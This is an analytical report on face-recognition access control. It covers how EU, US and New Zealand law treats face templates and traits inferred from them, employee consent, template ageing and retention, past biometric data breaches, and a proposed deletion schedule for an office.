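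| Block shuffling | Yes, at least gender | Yes, if it can export templates or see scores | Yes | Yes |
| Strong random noise | No, but matching fails too | No | No | No key exists |
| Homomorphic encryption | No | Only with the key or the scores | Only with the key or the scores | Yes |

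## What a person enrolled at a door has agreed to

A new employee at an office with face recognition typically signs a short form stating that the company will use her face to control access. The company or its vendor may then also be able to estimate her age, gender or ethnicity from the stored template of her face. Whether the form permits this depends on whether the law protects the template and treats the inferred trait as sensitive, how specific her agreement was, and whether she was free to refuse. The EU and New Zealand also restrict some kinds of inference directly.

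### The legal status of the template

PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, a guide to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), splits the definition of biometric data in Article 4(14) into four criteria. The information must be personal data, come from specific technical processing, describe physical or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The template computed from a badge photograph meets these criteria, but the photograph itself normally does not, because under recital 51 photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them with technical means that allow identification.

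Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Marshalkin points out that the definition of biometric data depends on what the data can do, while the prohibition depends on what the holder uses them for. An access system's templates meet both conditions. The Italian and French regulators each fined Clearview AI, which stores embeddings of faces from billions of images, €20 million.

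The difference between the two conditions matters when someone reuses the templates. A vendor that runs an age classifier over a gallery is not identifying anyone in that step, so it could argue that Article 9's biometric clause does not cover it. EDPB guidance on video cameras exempts systems that only classify people, for example by age or gender, without generating templates to identify them. A door operator can't easily rely on that exemption, because its templates exist to identify people.

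In the US, Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) covers scans of face geometry and any information based on them that a company uses to identify someone. This applies however the company converts or stores the information, so encrypted templates probably count. The act does not apply to state and local government agencies, contractors working for them, or banks covered by federal financial privacy law. It therefore protects an employee at a private warehouse in Chicago, but perhaps not a traveller at a city-run airport.

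BIPA excludes demographic data and physical descriptions, such as height and hair colour, from its definition of a biometric identifier. It therefore probably does not protect an age estimate on its own, even though it protects the template from which the estimate was computed.

### Inferred traits as sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR covers biometric and genetic data and information about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation. It also covers data that reveal someone's race or ethnic origin, politics, religion, philosophical convictions or membership of a trade union. Neither this list nor the identical one in the UK's version includes age or gender. An employee's estimated age is therefore ordinary personal data, like the date of birth in her staff record, and only the GDPR's general rules protect it.

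Ethnicity is on the list, but a template doesn't explicitly record it. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on indirect information of this kind in August 2022, in case C-184/20. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded institution to file a declaration of private interests, which the authorities would publish online. The declaration named the person's spouse or partner, which could reveal sexual orientation. The court ruled that publishing the declaration would count as processing sensitive data.

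Two later rulings extended this approach, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*. In a 2023 case about Facebook's owner, Meta, the court held that data on visits to health-related or religious websites can be sensitive even if the company isn't looking for sensitive information or any conclusion about the visitor is wrong. In 2024 it treated online orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, even though customers may be ordering for somebody else.

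The CJEU limited this approach in *Case C-474/24* (July 2026), in which four athletes objected to Austrian anti-doping bodies publishing their names, bans and offences online. The court repeated that data are sensitive if someone can work out a person's health from them by "collation or deduction". But it held that a notice of a doping ban normally reveals nothing about health, and that even naming the banned substance is generally not enough. The substance's name can become health data when combined with other information, for example that the athlete took it for a medical condition.

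The court's reasoning applies quite well to templates, because inferring ethnicity from one with a classifier or a neighbour vote is plausibly a form of collation or deduction. The operator could not rely on the inferences being wrong as a defence, because the court does not require them to be right. On this reading, every gallery of readable templates contains data revealing ethnic origin.

The opposite reading also has support. In the Lithuanian and medicine cases, an ordinary reader could draw the conclusion from the information itself, which nobody can do by reading the 512 numbers in a template. If it were enough that someone could run a classifier, every staff photograph would be sensitive data, yet under recital 51 photographs should not systematically count as such. The doping ruling suggests a middle position. A template held by someone without the recognition network resembles the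 bare name of a substance, while a vendor that has the template, the network and labelled faces also has the "other information".

The CJEU doesn't seem to have ruled on whether face templates count as data revealing ethnic origin. The question makes little difference while an operator uses templates to recognise people, because Article 9 already covers them as biometric data. It would matter for a vendor that keeps templates for some other purpose and claims that the biometric clause no longer applies. If templates also count as data revealing ethnic origin, the vendor still needs an exception under Article 9.

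### Consent to recognition and consent to inference

Explicit consent under Article 9 of the GDPR covers only "one or more specified purposes". The principle of purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b) also requires an organisation to collect data for specified purposes and not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Processing, as the regulation defines it, includes retrieving, using and combining data. Running a classifier on a stored template is therefore a new operation that needs its own justification, even though nobody takes a new picture.

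Suppose the employee's form names "access control" as the purpose, and a year later the company wants to estimate the ethnic make-up of each department from the templates. Article 6(4) lists what an organisation has to consider if it has neither consent nor a specific law for the new purpose:

- the link between the old and the new purpose
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
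- the nature of the data, especially whether they are in a special category
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption

The company would fail on almost every point. Workforce statistics have little to do with opening doors, the employees depend on the company for their income, the data are biometric, and the results could lead to discrimination. The company would also need an exception under Article 9 for the ethnicity data. Searching the gallery for people enrolled under two names would probably pass, because it helps secure the same doors.

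This is the legal answer to function creep. Marshalkin argues that purpose limitation and security rules are the right way to deal with misuse of age estimators, because the numbers inside such a program exist for only milliseconds. An access system stores its templates, so its operator may be tempted to reuse them for as long as they are kept. Reuse is also hard to notice, because an employee might see a new camera in the corridor but not a software update that adds a column of estimated ages to a database.

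Under section 15(b) of BIPA, before a private company obtains someone's biometric data, it must tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data, state the specific purpose and the length of time, and get a written release. A form that mentions only access control does not authorise inferring ethnicity. But these duties arise when the company obtains the data, and the act has no separate clause that stops a company from putting data it already holds to a new use. An employee could argue that the original notice was incomplete, which would be easier to prove if the company had planned the inference from the start. She has weaker protection against new uses of her data than she would under the GDPR.

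Under BIPA, a company generally needs an employee's consent to disclose their template, and section 15(c) forbids selling, leasing, trading or otherwise profiting from templates even with consent. Employees can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. A company that failed to notify 5,000 employees could owe between $5 million and $25 million. Since August 2024, repeated collection of the same data from the same person by the same method has counted as a single violation. Without that change, an employee who used the door 500 times a year could in theory claim $500,000 for one year of negligence.

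Vendors' assurances about deleted photographs may lead an employee to believe that trait inference is impossible. Even a form that listed it as a purpose would then not mean much to that employee.

### Freedom to refuse

Consent is valid under the GDPR only if people can refuse without suffering for it, which is difficult for employees. In February 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ordered Serco Leisure and several associated trusts to stop using face recognition and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. The organisations had not clearly offered staff an alternative and had presented the scans as a requirement for getting paid. The ICO found that employees were unlikely to feel able to say no, and noted that cards or fobs would have been less intrusive.

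Spain's regulator, the AEPD, took a similar view in its November 2023 guidance on biometric attendance and access control. It treats both verification and identification as processing special-category data. It considers consent generally unsuitable as a justification in employment because of the imbalance of power between employer and worker. An employer would need a law that specifically authorises biometric checks, and the AEPD did not find one in Spanish employment law.

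Under these decisions, consent is freely given only if there is another way in, such as a badge. But if the badge works well enough for people who refuse, the employer will struggle to show that it needs face recognition for everyone else. A high-security laboratory can perhaps argue that badges are too easy to lend, but an ordinary office would find that hard.

BIPA's definition of a written release includes one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". A company in Illinois can therefore make signing a requirement for a new employee to keep her job, and her signature is still valid.

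Pupils have even less freedom to refuse than employees. In February 2020 an administrative court in Marseille annulled a regional plan for face recognition at the entrances of two secondary schools. The court found that pupils, who are under the school's authority, could not consent freely, and that the region had not shown why badge checks would not be enough. A tenant who objects alone may have no other way into her home, but tenants can sometimes resist as a group. In 2019 the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a housing complex in Brooklyn, dropped a plan for face recognition at the entrance after residents objected.

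### The EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that categorise individuals based on their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and consent does not lift it. It does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or some uses in law enforcement.

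The list omits age, gender and health. Systems that infer these traits could still fall under the act's stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected attributes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) link those attributes to the list in Article 9 of the GDPR. The law firm Hogan Lovells concludes that software that assigns customers an age or gender from their faces is outside the high-risk rules. The table shows how the EU rules treat different traits, using the Commission's draft for the last column.

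| Inferred trait | Special category under the GDPR | Banned by the AI Act | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | No | No | No |
| Gender | No | No | No |
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes, for race | Yes, where the ban does not apply |
| Political opinions, religion, sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the ban does not apply |
| Health | Yes | No | Yes |

Age, the trait that access systems have the most obvious reasons to infer, therefore has the least protection. The EU AI Act's transparency rules still apply. Under Article 50(3), an organisation that uses a biometric categorisation system must inform the people exposed to it, and age is one of the categories the act covers. The act's definition of biometric data has no identification requirement, so a vendor cannot avoid these rules by arguing that its classifier identifies nobody.

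The door system itself usually falls outside the high-risk rules, even when it searches a whole gallery. Those rules cover "remote" identification, which happens without a person's active involvement. The European Commission gives the example of a power plant that compares each face at the entrance with a database of everyone allowed in. It considers this outside the rules because people deliberately present themselves to the camera. It takes the same view of a corridor that recognises registered visitors as they walk through without stopping. The draft's test is therefore whether people knowingly take part. An employee does so even if she had no real choice about enrolling.

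*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026. It added prohibitions on AI-generated intimate images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, and left the categorisation ban unchanged. The National Law Review reports that the high-risk rules for biometric categorisation will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

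The Omnibus also widened an exception for detecting and correcting bias in AI systems. Under the new Article 4a, companies may process special-category data for this purpose if doing so is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice. A face-recognition vendor might use the exception to check whether its network confuses Asian employees more often than white ones. The vendor must delete the sensitive data afterwards and may not let other parties access them. It could hardly use this article to justify a permanent ethnicity field in a customer's gallery.

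The July regulation did not amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission published the AI changes alongside proposals to amend the GDPR. One of these proposals would allow biometric verification without explicit consent where the template, or the means needed to use it, is under the person's sole control. That would help an employer who stores templates on employees' own cards or phones, but not one who searches a central gallery.

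### New Zealand's limits on categorisation

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner issued a Biometric Processing Privacy Code in 2025. It took effect on 3 November that year, and organisations already using biometrics had until August 2026 to comply. Before collecting biometric data, an organisation must check that the processing is effective and proportionate, and it must tell people about it.

The code also generally bars organisations from using biometric categorisation to predict people's emotions or to infer traits such as ethnicity or sex. This is stricter on gender than the AI Act, which neither bans gender inference nor counts it as high-risk. The code seems more lenient on age, because organisations may need to estimate it to apply a legal age limit.

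### Hard cases

Suppose a nightclub's gate estimates each visitor's age from a live picture to keep out anyone under 18, and stores nothing. In a 2022 report on Yoti, a British age-estimation company, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) concluded that such estimates do not involve special-category data, because Yoti does not use them to identify anyone. The ICO left open whether the numbers inside the program are biometric data. Its 2024 guidance suggests that protections may apply if identification is possible, even if nobody intends it.

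Marshalkin argues that age estimators should fall outside the definition because they identify people poorly. But regulators can object to an age estimator without deciding whether it meets the definition. In July 2025 the French regulator, CNIL, found age-estimating cameras in tobacco shops neither necessary nor proportionate, although they processed pictures locally and stored none. The cameras scanned every customer continuously, while a nightclub visitor can choose to show an identity card instead of using the gate.

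Marshalkin's argument no longer applies if the club also recognises its members and estimates their ages from stored templates, because those templates identify people. The club could more simply and accurately check each member's identity card at enrolment and store only the date from which the member may enter.

An employer might run an age classifier over the stored face templates to count how many employees will reach retirement age within ten years, keeping only the total. The GDPR treats further processing for statistical purposes as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place, so the employer could argue that this use is allowed. But recital 39 allows processing only if other means could not reasonably achieve the purpose, and the employer already has everyone's date of birth. A query to the staff database would also be more accurate.

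The argument is stronger for contractors and visitors, whose ages the employer may not know, but the employer would still have to explain why it needs to know them. Profiling means evaluating personal aspects of someone, and according to the European Commission, whether sorting people by age or sex counts as profiling depends on the purpose. If the employer used the age estimates to choose people for redundancy, it would be evaluating them individually, and the AI Act's high-risk rules for employment could apply, along with laws against age discrimination.

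A vendor that hosts galleries for 200 companies may want to use the templates to train a better matching program. Under the GDPR, a vendor that processes data on a customer's behalf may do so only on the customer's instructions. If it processes the data for its own purpose, it becomes responsible for that processing and needs its own legal basis. The employees' agreement with their employer does not provide one, since they agreed only to the use of their templates at their employer's door.

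In Illinois, section 15(c) raises the question of whether the vendor is "otherwise profiting" from the templates. The vendor could argue that it sells an improved program, not the templates, and employees could respond that their faces made the program more valuable. Deleting the templates later would not undo the training. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app company, by requiring it to delete users' photographs and the face-recognition models it had trained on them. If the vendor also had access to staff records, it could train a classifier for ethnicity. In the EU, using that classifier on individual employees would probably violate the AI Act's ban, even if the contract allowed it.

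An employer might store face templates from which a classifier could infer ethnicity, but use them only to open doors and have no plans for anything else. It has not categorised anyone, so it has not broken the AI Act's ban or New Zealand's limits on categorisation. Under the broad reading of the CJEU's rulings, it still holds data revealing ethnic origin, because that inference is possible. Whether the employee has lost anything is partly a moral question, on which the law is inconsistent.

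### Whether the capacity to infer is itself a harm

An employer's capacity to infer sensitive traits is arguably harmful even if unused, because an employee cannot tell whether her employer has never run a classifier or runs one every month. The inference leaves no record she can inspect. If she belongs to a minority that her employer might mistreat, she has reason to worry in both cases. She also can't replace her face as she could a password. The Illinois legislature gave this as a reason for passing BIPA, and found that someone whose biometric data are compromised "has no recourse".

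In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Supreme Court of Illinois held that a violation of the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act is enough to sue. A mother had sued an amusement park that scanned her 14-year-old son's thumb for a season pass without the required notice and release. She did not allege that anyone had misused the print.

The opposing argument is that many harmless records can also reveal sensitive traits. An employee's surname, birthplace or badge photograph may reveal her ethnicity at least as well as a template. If possessing such information were a harm in itself, every personnel department would constantly be harming its staff, and the law could not single out the employer who actually sorts them by ethnicity. Marshalkin makes a similar point about age estimators, whose internal numbers contain some information about identity, as photographs do.

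Treating a template's capacity to reveal a trait as the harm would also mean removing the trait, which makes a door wrongly reject more people. Many employees would probably accept a template that could reveal their gender, which their colleagues already know, if the door wrongly rejected them less often.

The comparison with photographs is weaker than it looks, because an employee who hands over a photograph knows that it shows her face and can take that into account. She probably does not know that the list of numbers in her template contains her approximate age. A vendor can also process the templates of a whole workforce in seconds.

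The capacity to infer traits from a template is therefore better understood as a risk imposed on the employee. Its size depends on who can read the template and whether anyone would notice an inference. An employer who already knows her age and gender adds little risk. A vendor that can read templates from hundreds of companies poses a larger one, and the employees have usually never dealt with it. They could reasonably expect the enrolment form to name that vendor, list the traits it could infer, and state whether it has promised not to infer them.

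## How long templates are kept, and where

Vendors of access systems often delete the enrolment photograph within moments but keep the template for as long as the person has access. Deleting the photograph prevents anyone from viewing it or running the best age estimators on it, but the template still identifies the employee and contains information about her traits. A program can even generate a recognisable face from an unprotected ArcFace embedding. To find out how long someone could estimate her age from the system, an employee has to ask when the company will delete the template and how many copies exist.

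### Why an old template stays informative

An old template reveals an employee's current age about as well as a new one, because her year of birth stays the same. For most people, gender and ethnic origin don't change either. Information about glasses and beards can go out of date, but an old template may still reveal that someone used to cover her hair.

Methods for inferring traits from templates are improving. With more training data, researchers predicted ethnicity from ArcFace embeddings far better in 2026 than in 2020. A company that finds little leakage today therefore can't rule out that a thief will infer more from the same templates in ten years. A thief can also keep an encrypted gallery for years in case the key leaks.

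### How fast templates age

Faces change, so a template gradually becomes less useful for matching. Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti (2025) measured this in *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* for short templates that fit easily on a chip card. They reduced each embedding to 64 or 128 numbers with PCA, rotated the result, and stored one bit per number to record whether it was positive. The software compares two templates by counting the bits that differ.

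They used the 566 people in the celebrity collection AgeDB who had pictures from at least three different ages. For each person they compared all pairs of photographs and fitted a straight line:

$$d = a + b\,\Delta$$

Here *d* is the number of differing positions, Δ is the number of years between the two photographs, *a* is the expected difference with no time gap, and *b* is the number of extra differing positions per year. The table shows the median over the 566 people, converted to decades.

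| Code length | Extra differing bits per decade | 95% confidence interval | Share of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1.357 | 1.109 to 1.658 | 2.1% |
| 128 bits | 2.571 | 2.049 to 3.140 | 2.0% |

Suppose a door accepts a code that differs from the stored template in at most 16 of 64 positions, and the code from a new picture of an employee typically differs in 10. Fifteen years later, the code from a new picture would typically differ from the same template in 12. She would still get in on most days, but a bad picture would be more likely to exceed the limit.

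Ganmati and colleagues conclude that shorter codes are more stable with age. That is true only if both lengths have the same limit on differing bits, and an engineer would normally allow about twice as many in a code twice as long. As a share of the code, the drift is nearly identical. They recommend re-enrolling people every 5 to 10 years, which seems sensible but isn't based on measured rejections. Their matching results by age group give true match rates below 1% at a false match rate of 1%, which is worse than accepting people at random. The drift figures in their introduction, 1.06 and 2.27 bits, are also lower than those in their results. Some of the drift may come from changes in cameras over the decades between photographs, not only from aging.

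The study did not test full embeddings, which seem to work well even as faces age. At a lenient threshold, the ArcFace network in Marshalkin's comparison matched nearly all pairs of photos of the same person taken 30 years apart. An operator has reason to replace templates every few years, but someone who steals a 20-year-old template can probably still use it to identify its owner.

### New recognition networks and the temptation to keep photographs

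Öztürk and colleagues note that operators rarely retrain their networks, because a new network requires everyone to enrol again. A company with 5,000 employees can compute the new embeddings on a server in minutes if it has kept their photographs, but if it has deleted them, a security officer who spends two minutes on each person needs about four working weeks. Operators therefore have a strong incentive to keep the photographs.

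But stored photographs reveal more than templates do, and anyone who gets them can run them through any future network or age estimator. The photographs are also as old as the original templates, so recomputing embeddings from them doesn't correct for ageing.

A company can avoid both problems by running the two networks side by side for a few weeks. When an employee presents her badge and her face matches the old template, the system computes a new embedding from the same picture, stores it and deletes the old one. Without the badge, the system would save a stranger's face under her name if the old network mistook the stranger for her. Anyone who doesn't come in during those weeks enrols again at the security desk.

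A vendor might also train a program to convert old embeddings into new ones, since well-trained networks arrange people in similar ways. A thief could use the same method to convert stolen templates into the embeddings of an open network, which can easily process labelled faces.

### Deadlines in law

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e), a company may keep data that identify people only for as long as it needs them for its purpose. If a company uses face recognition to control a door, it needs a person's template only until that person stops using the door. Regulators can also set a deadline. When the ICO ordered Serco Leisure to stop scanning its staff, it gave the company three months to destroy all biometric data that it was not legally required to keep.

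Section 15(a) of Illinois's BIPA is more specific. A private company that holds templates must publish a written policy with a retention schedule. It must permanently destroy a template once it has fulfilled the initial purpose of collecting it, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. If a company collected an employee's template to open doors for her, that purpose normally ends the day she leaves, so the company normally can't keep the template for another three years. The three-year limit matters more for someone like a gym member who stops coming without cancelling.

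Keeping a template too long can by itself be grounds for a lawsuit. In *Fox v. Dakkota Integrated Systems* (2020), a former employee alleged that after she left, her employer kept the hand scan it had used for timekeeping. A US federal appeals court held that unlawfully keeping biometric data is as concrete an injury as unlawfully collecting it.

Texas's biometric law covers records of face geometry that a company captures for a commercial purpose. The company must destroy them within a reasonable time, and no later than one year after the purpose for collecting them expires. If an employer collected them for security, the law presumes that the purpose expires when the employment ends. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

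### Estimates and models made from templates

Deleting a template does not delete data already computed from it, such as age estimates that a vendor has saved in a separate column. Under the GDPR, these estimates are personal data with their own storage limit. BIPA's deletion deadline probably doesn't apply to them, because the act excludes demographic data.

A vendor may also have used the templates to train a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete such models in individual cases. The photo app company Everalbum had promised to delete the pictures of users who deactivated their accounts, but according to the FTC it kept them indefinitely. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete those pictures, the models, and the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented.

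In December 2023 the FTC took similar action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The order banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years. It also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

These orders bind only the companies named in them, but other vendors that train on their customers' templates may still have to undo that training. A vendor can't simply remove the templates of one customer's employees from a finished network. It would usually have to retrain without them, which is possible only if it recorded which templates went into which model.

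### The BioStar 2 exposure

In August 2019, the security researchers Noam Rotem and Ran Locar found that they could read a database of BioStar 2, Suprema's access-control platform, with an ordinary web browser. According to vpnMentor's *Data Breach in Biometric Security Platform Affecting Millions of Users* (2019), the team found the database on 5 August and contacted Suprema two days later, and the company closed the hole on 13 August.

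The database held 27.8 million records, including more than a million fingerprint records, plain-text passwords, home addresses, and logs of who had entered which building. The team also lists "facial recognition information and images of users", but doesn't specify whether this included face templates. It describes the database as largely unencrypted and says that Suprema had stored actual fingerprints, which a criminal could copy, instead of irreversible codes.

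Whether there were templates alongside the images hardly matters for trait inference, because anyone who copied the images could run an age estimator on them directly or compute embeddings from them with any network.

It remains unclear whether anyone copied the exposed records. Suprema's president, quoted in Biometric Update's *Suprema issues statement on biometric records exposure*, said that there was no sign of a download and that the exposure affected only a limited number of customers, those using one cloud interface. Rotem told Verdict that the company's investigators had never asked the researchers where they had connected from, so the investigators could not know who else had accessed the database.

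Tile Mountain, a British tile retailer, was reportedly one of the companies affected. It told ITPro (*Massive biometric data breach found in system used by banks*) that it had not been an active Suprema customer since February 2018 and had since kept its biometric data on its own servers. If the exposed database did contain its records, they were still there about 18 months after it stopped being an active customer.

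Suprema later extended encryption to any data that could be linked to a person, in version 2.8 of BioStar 2. Biometric Update's *Suprema launches new BioStar 2 biometric platform with upgraded encryption and cybersecurity* describes face and fingerprint templates as already encrypted by then. Suprema now tells customers that it encrypts all data before storing them on a server, device or card.

### The NYC Health + Hospitals breach

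New York's public hospital system, NYC Health + Hospitals, disclosed a larger breach on 24 March 2026. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) reports that an intruder had access to some of its systems from about 25 November 2025 to 11 February 2026 and copied files. The intruder apparently got in through a breach at an outside vendor, which the notice does not name. The hospital system noticed suspicious activity on 2 February, nine days before the access ended.

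The notice lists two kinds of biometric data, fingerprints and palm prints. It does not list face images or face templates. The list may be incomplete, since it is introduced with "including" and the review was still under way, but there is no public evidence that face templates leaked.

At least 1.8 million people were affected, but that figure covers all kinds of data, and nobody has published how many people's prints were in the files. Biometric Update's *Data breach exposes medical, financial, biometric data of 1.8 million* (2026) says it is unknown whether the prints belonged to staff, applicants or patients. The Next Web's *Hackers stole fingerprints and medical data from 1.8 million people* (2026) suggests they came from background checks on new staff. If so, the hospital system may have kept prints long after the check that required them.

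In a letter of 4 June, Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate HELP Committee (2026), asked the hospital system how it was identifying any further information the intruder may have accessed. In late July, an extortion group called LeakNet claimed to hold data on more than 12 million people. SC Media's *Data extortion group claims 12 million patient records stolen* (2026) reported that no one had confirmed the figure.

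The hospital system offered 24 months of free credit monitoring to everyone who had been an employee or patient since 2020. That can help someone whose bank details leaked, but their fingerprints will be the same in 2029.

### Central storage, cards and phones

The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024) compared central storage with storage in the passenger's hands for airports that use face recognition to speed passengers through security, baggage drop-off, boarding and lounges. The Board examined four arrangements:

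| Where the template is | Who controls it | How long it stays there | Compatible with the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's own device | Passenger | Up to the passenger; the airport deletes its data shortly after the match | Yes, in principle |
| Airport database, encrypted | Passenger, who alone has the key | For example, until a year after the last flight | Yes, in principle, if the operator can justify the period |
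| Airport database, encrypted | Airport, which has the key | Usually 48 hours | No |
| Airline's cloud, encrypted | Airline or its provider, which has the key | Possibly as long as the customer has an account | No |

The Board gave more weight to who controls the templates than to how long they are kept. It rejected a database that the airport would empty after 48 hours, but could accept one that keeps templates for a year or more if only the passengers can unlock them. It reasoned that a breach of a central database could let someone identify passengers elsewhere, and that airports can speed up queues in less intrusive ways.

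The Board had received no reason for the long storage period in the second arrangement. It recommended making the period as short as possible and letting passengers choose their own.

The European Data Protection Board's opinion covers passengers, explicitly excludes staff, and does not examine whether passengers' consent would be valid. An office can still apply its comparison of storage options. If employees keep their templates on a card or phone, the employer has no gallery on which to run a classifier and no template to delete when someone leaves. The opinion also mentions that a passenger could print the template on paper.

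However, a card does not stop the employer from collecting new data. The camera still takes a picture every morning, and the reader computes a new embedding from it. If the software saves these embeddings, the employer still has a central gallery. Enrolment software can also keep a copy of the template on the card. The card protects employees only if the system deletes everything right after the match, as the Board assumed for the first arrangement.

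Cards also have drawbacks. An employee who forgets hers can't get in by face alone, and one who loses it has to enrol again. These drawbacks are small in an office where people already carry badges.

### A schedule for a 500-person office

Suppose an office of 500 people uses central storage, has a valid legal basis for it and pays a vendor to host a copy of the gallery. Every year 75 employees leave and others replace them. About 40 visitors come each working day, or 10,000 a year. If the office enrolled everyone and deleted nothing, after ten years it would hold templates of 500 current employees, 750 former employees and up to 100,000 visitors.

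The periods below are a proposal. No law prescribes them, but they fall well within the Illinois and Texas limits.

| Data | When to delete |
|---|---|
| Enrolment photograph | The same day, after a successful test at the door |
| Staff template | When the employee switches to a badge; replace it every five years |
| Visitor template | Don't create one; issue a badge that expires that evening |
| Leaver's template | On the last working day, from the server and every door reader |
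| Picture and embedding from a failed match | Within seconds |
| Log entry for a failed match (time and door only) | After 30 days |
| Backups containing templates | After 30 days |
| Vendor's copy | Within 7 days of the office's own deletion; all copies within 30 days of the contract's end |

Records of **failed matches** are easy to overlook. If 500 employees each use the door four times a day and the system wrongly rejects 1% of attempts, it fails 20 times a day, or about 5,000 times a year. Some systems may save the pictures from these failures so that engineers can adjust the threshold. Those pictures would include passers-by who never enrolled, and the European Data Protection Board considers it essential that cameras don't scan people who have not consented. The log of failed matches should also leave out similarity scores, because someone could use them for a neighbour vote.

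**Backups** can preserve a template after the original is deleted. For example, an office that keeps nightly backups for 30 days might delete an employee's template on the evening she leaves, Friday, 5 March 2027, but the previous night's backup would still contain it until 3 April. If the vendor deletes its copy on 12 March and also keeps nightly backups for 30 days, its last copy disappears on 10 April, five weeks after she left. If the office kept its monthly backups for seven years, as it might for its accounts, her template would survive until 2034.

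The office could also leave templates out of its backups. If it lost the gallery, re-enrolling 500 people at a minute each would take about one working day. If it backs them up, it needs a list of deleted employee numbers so that restoring an old backup doesn't bring back former employees' templates.

The contract covering **vendor copies** should bar the vendor from training on the templates or inferring traits from them, and require it to report breaches to both current and former customers. Once a month, the office can ask the vendor for the employee numbers in its gallery and compare them with the payroll. Any number that appears only on the vendor's list belongs to a template the vendor should have deleted. With 75 employees leaving each year, about six numbers should disappear from that list each month.
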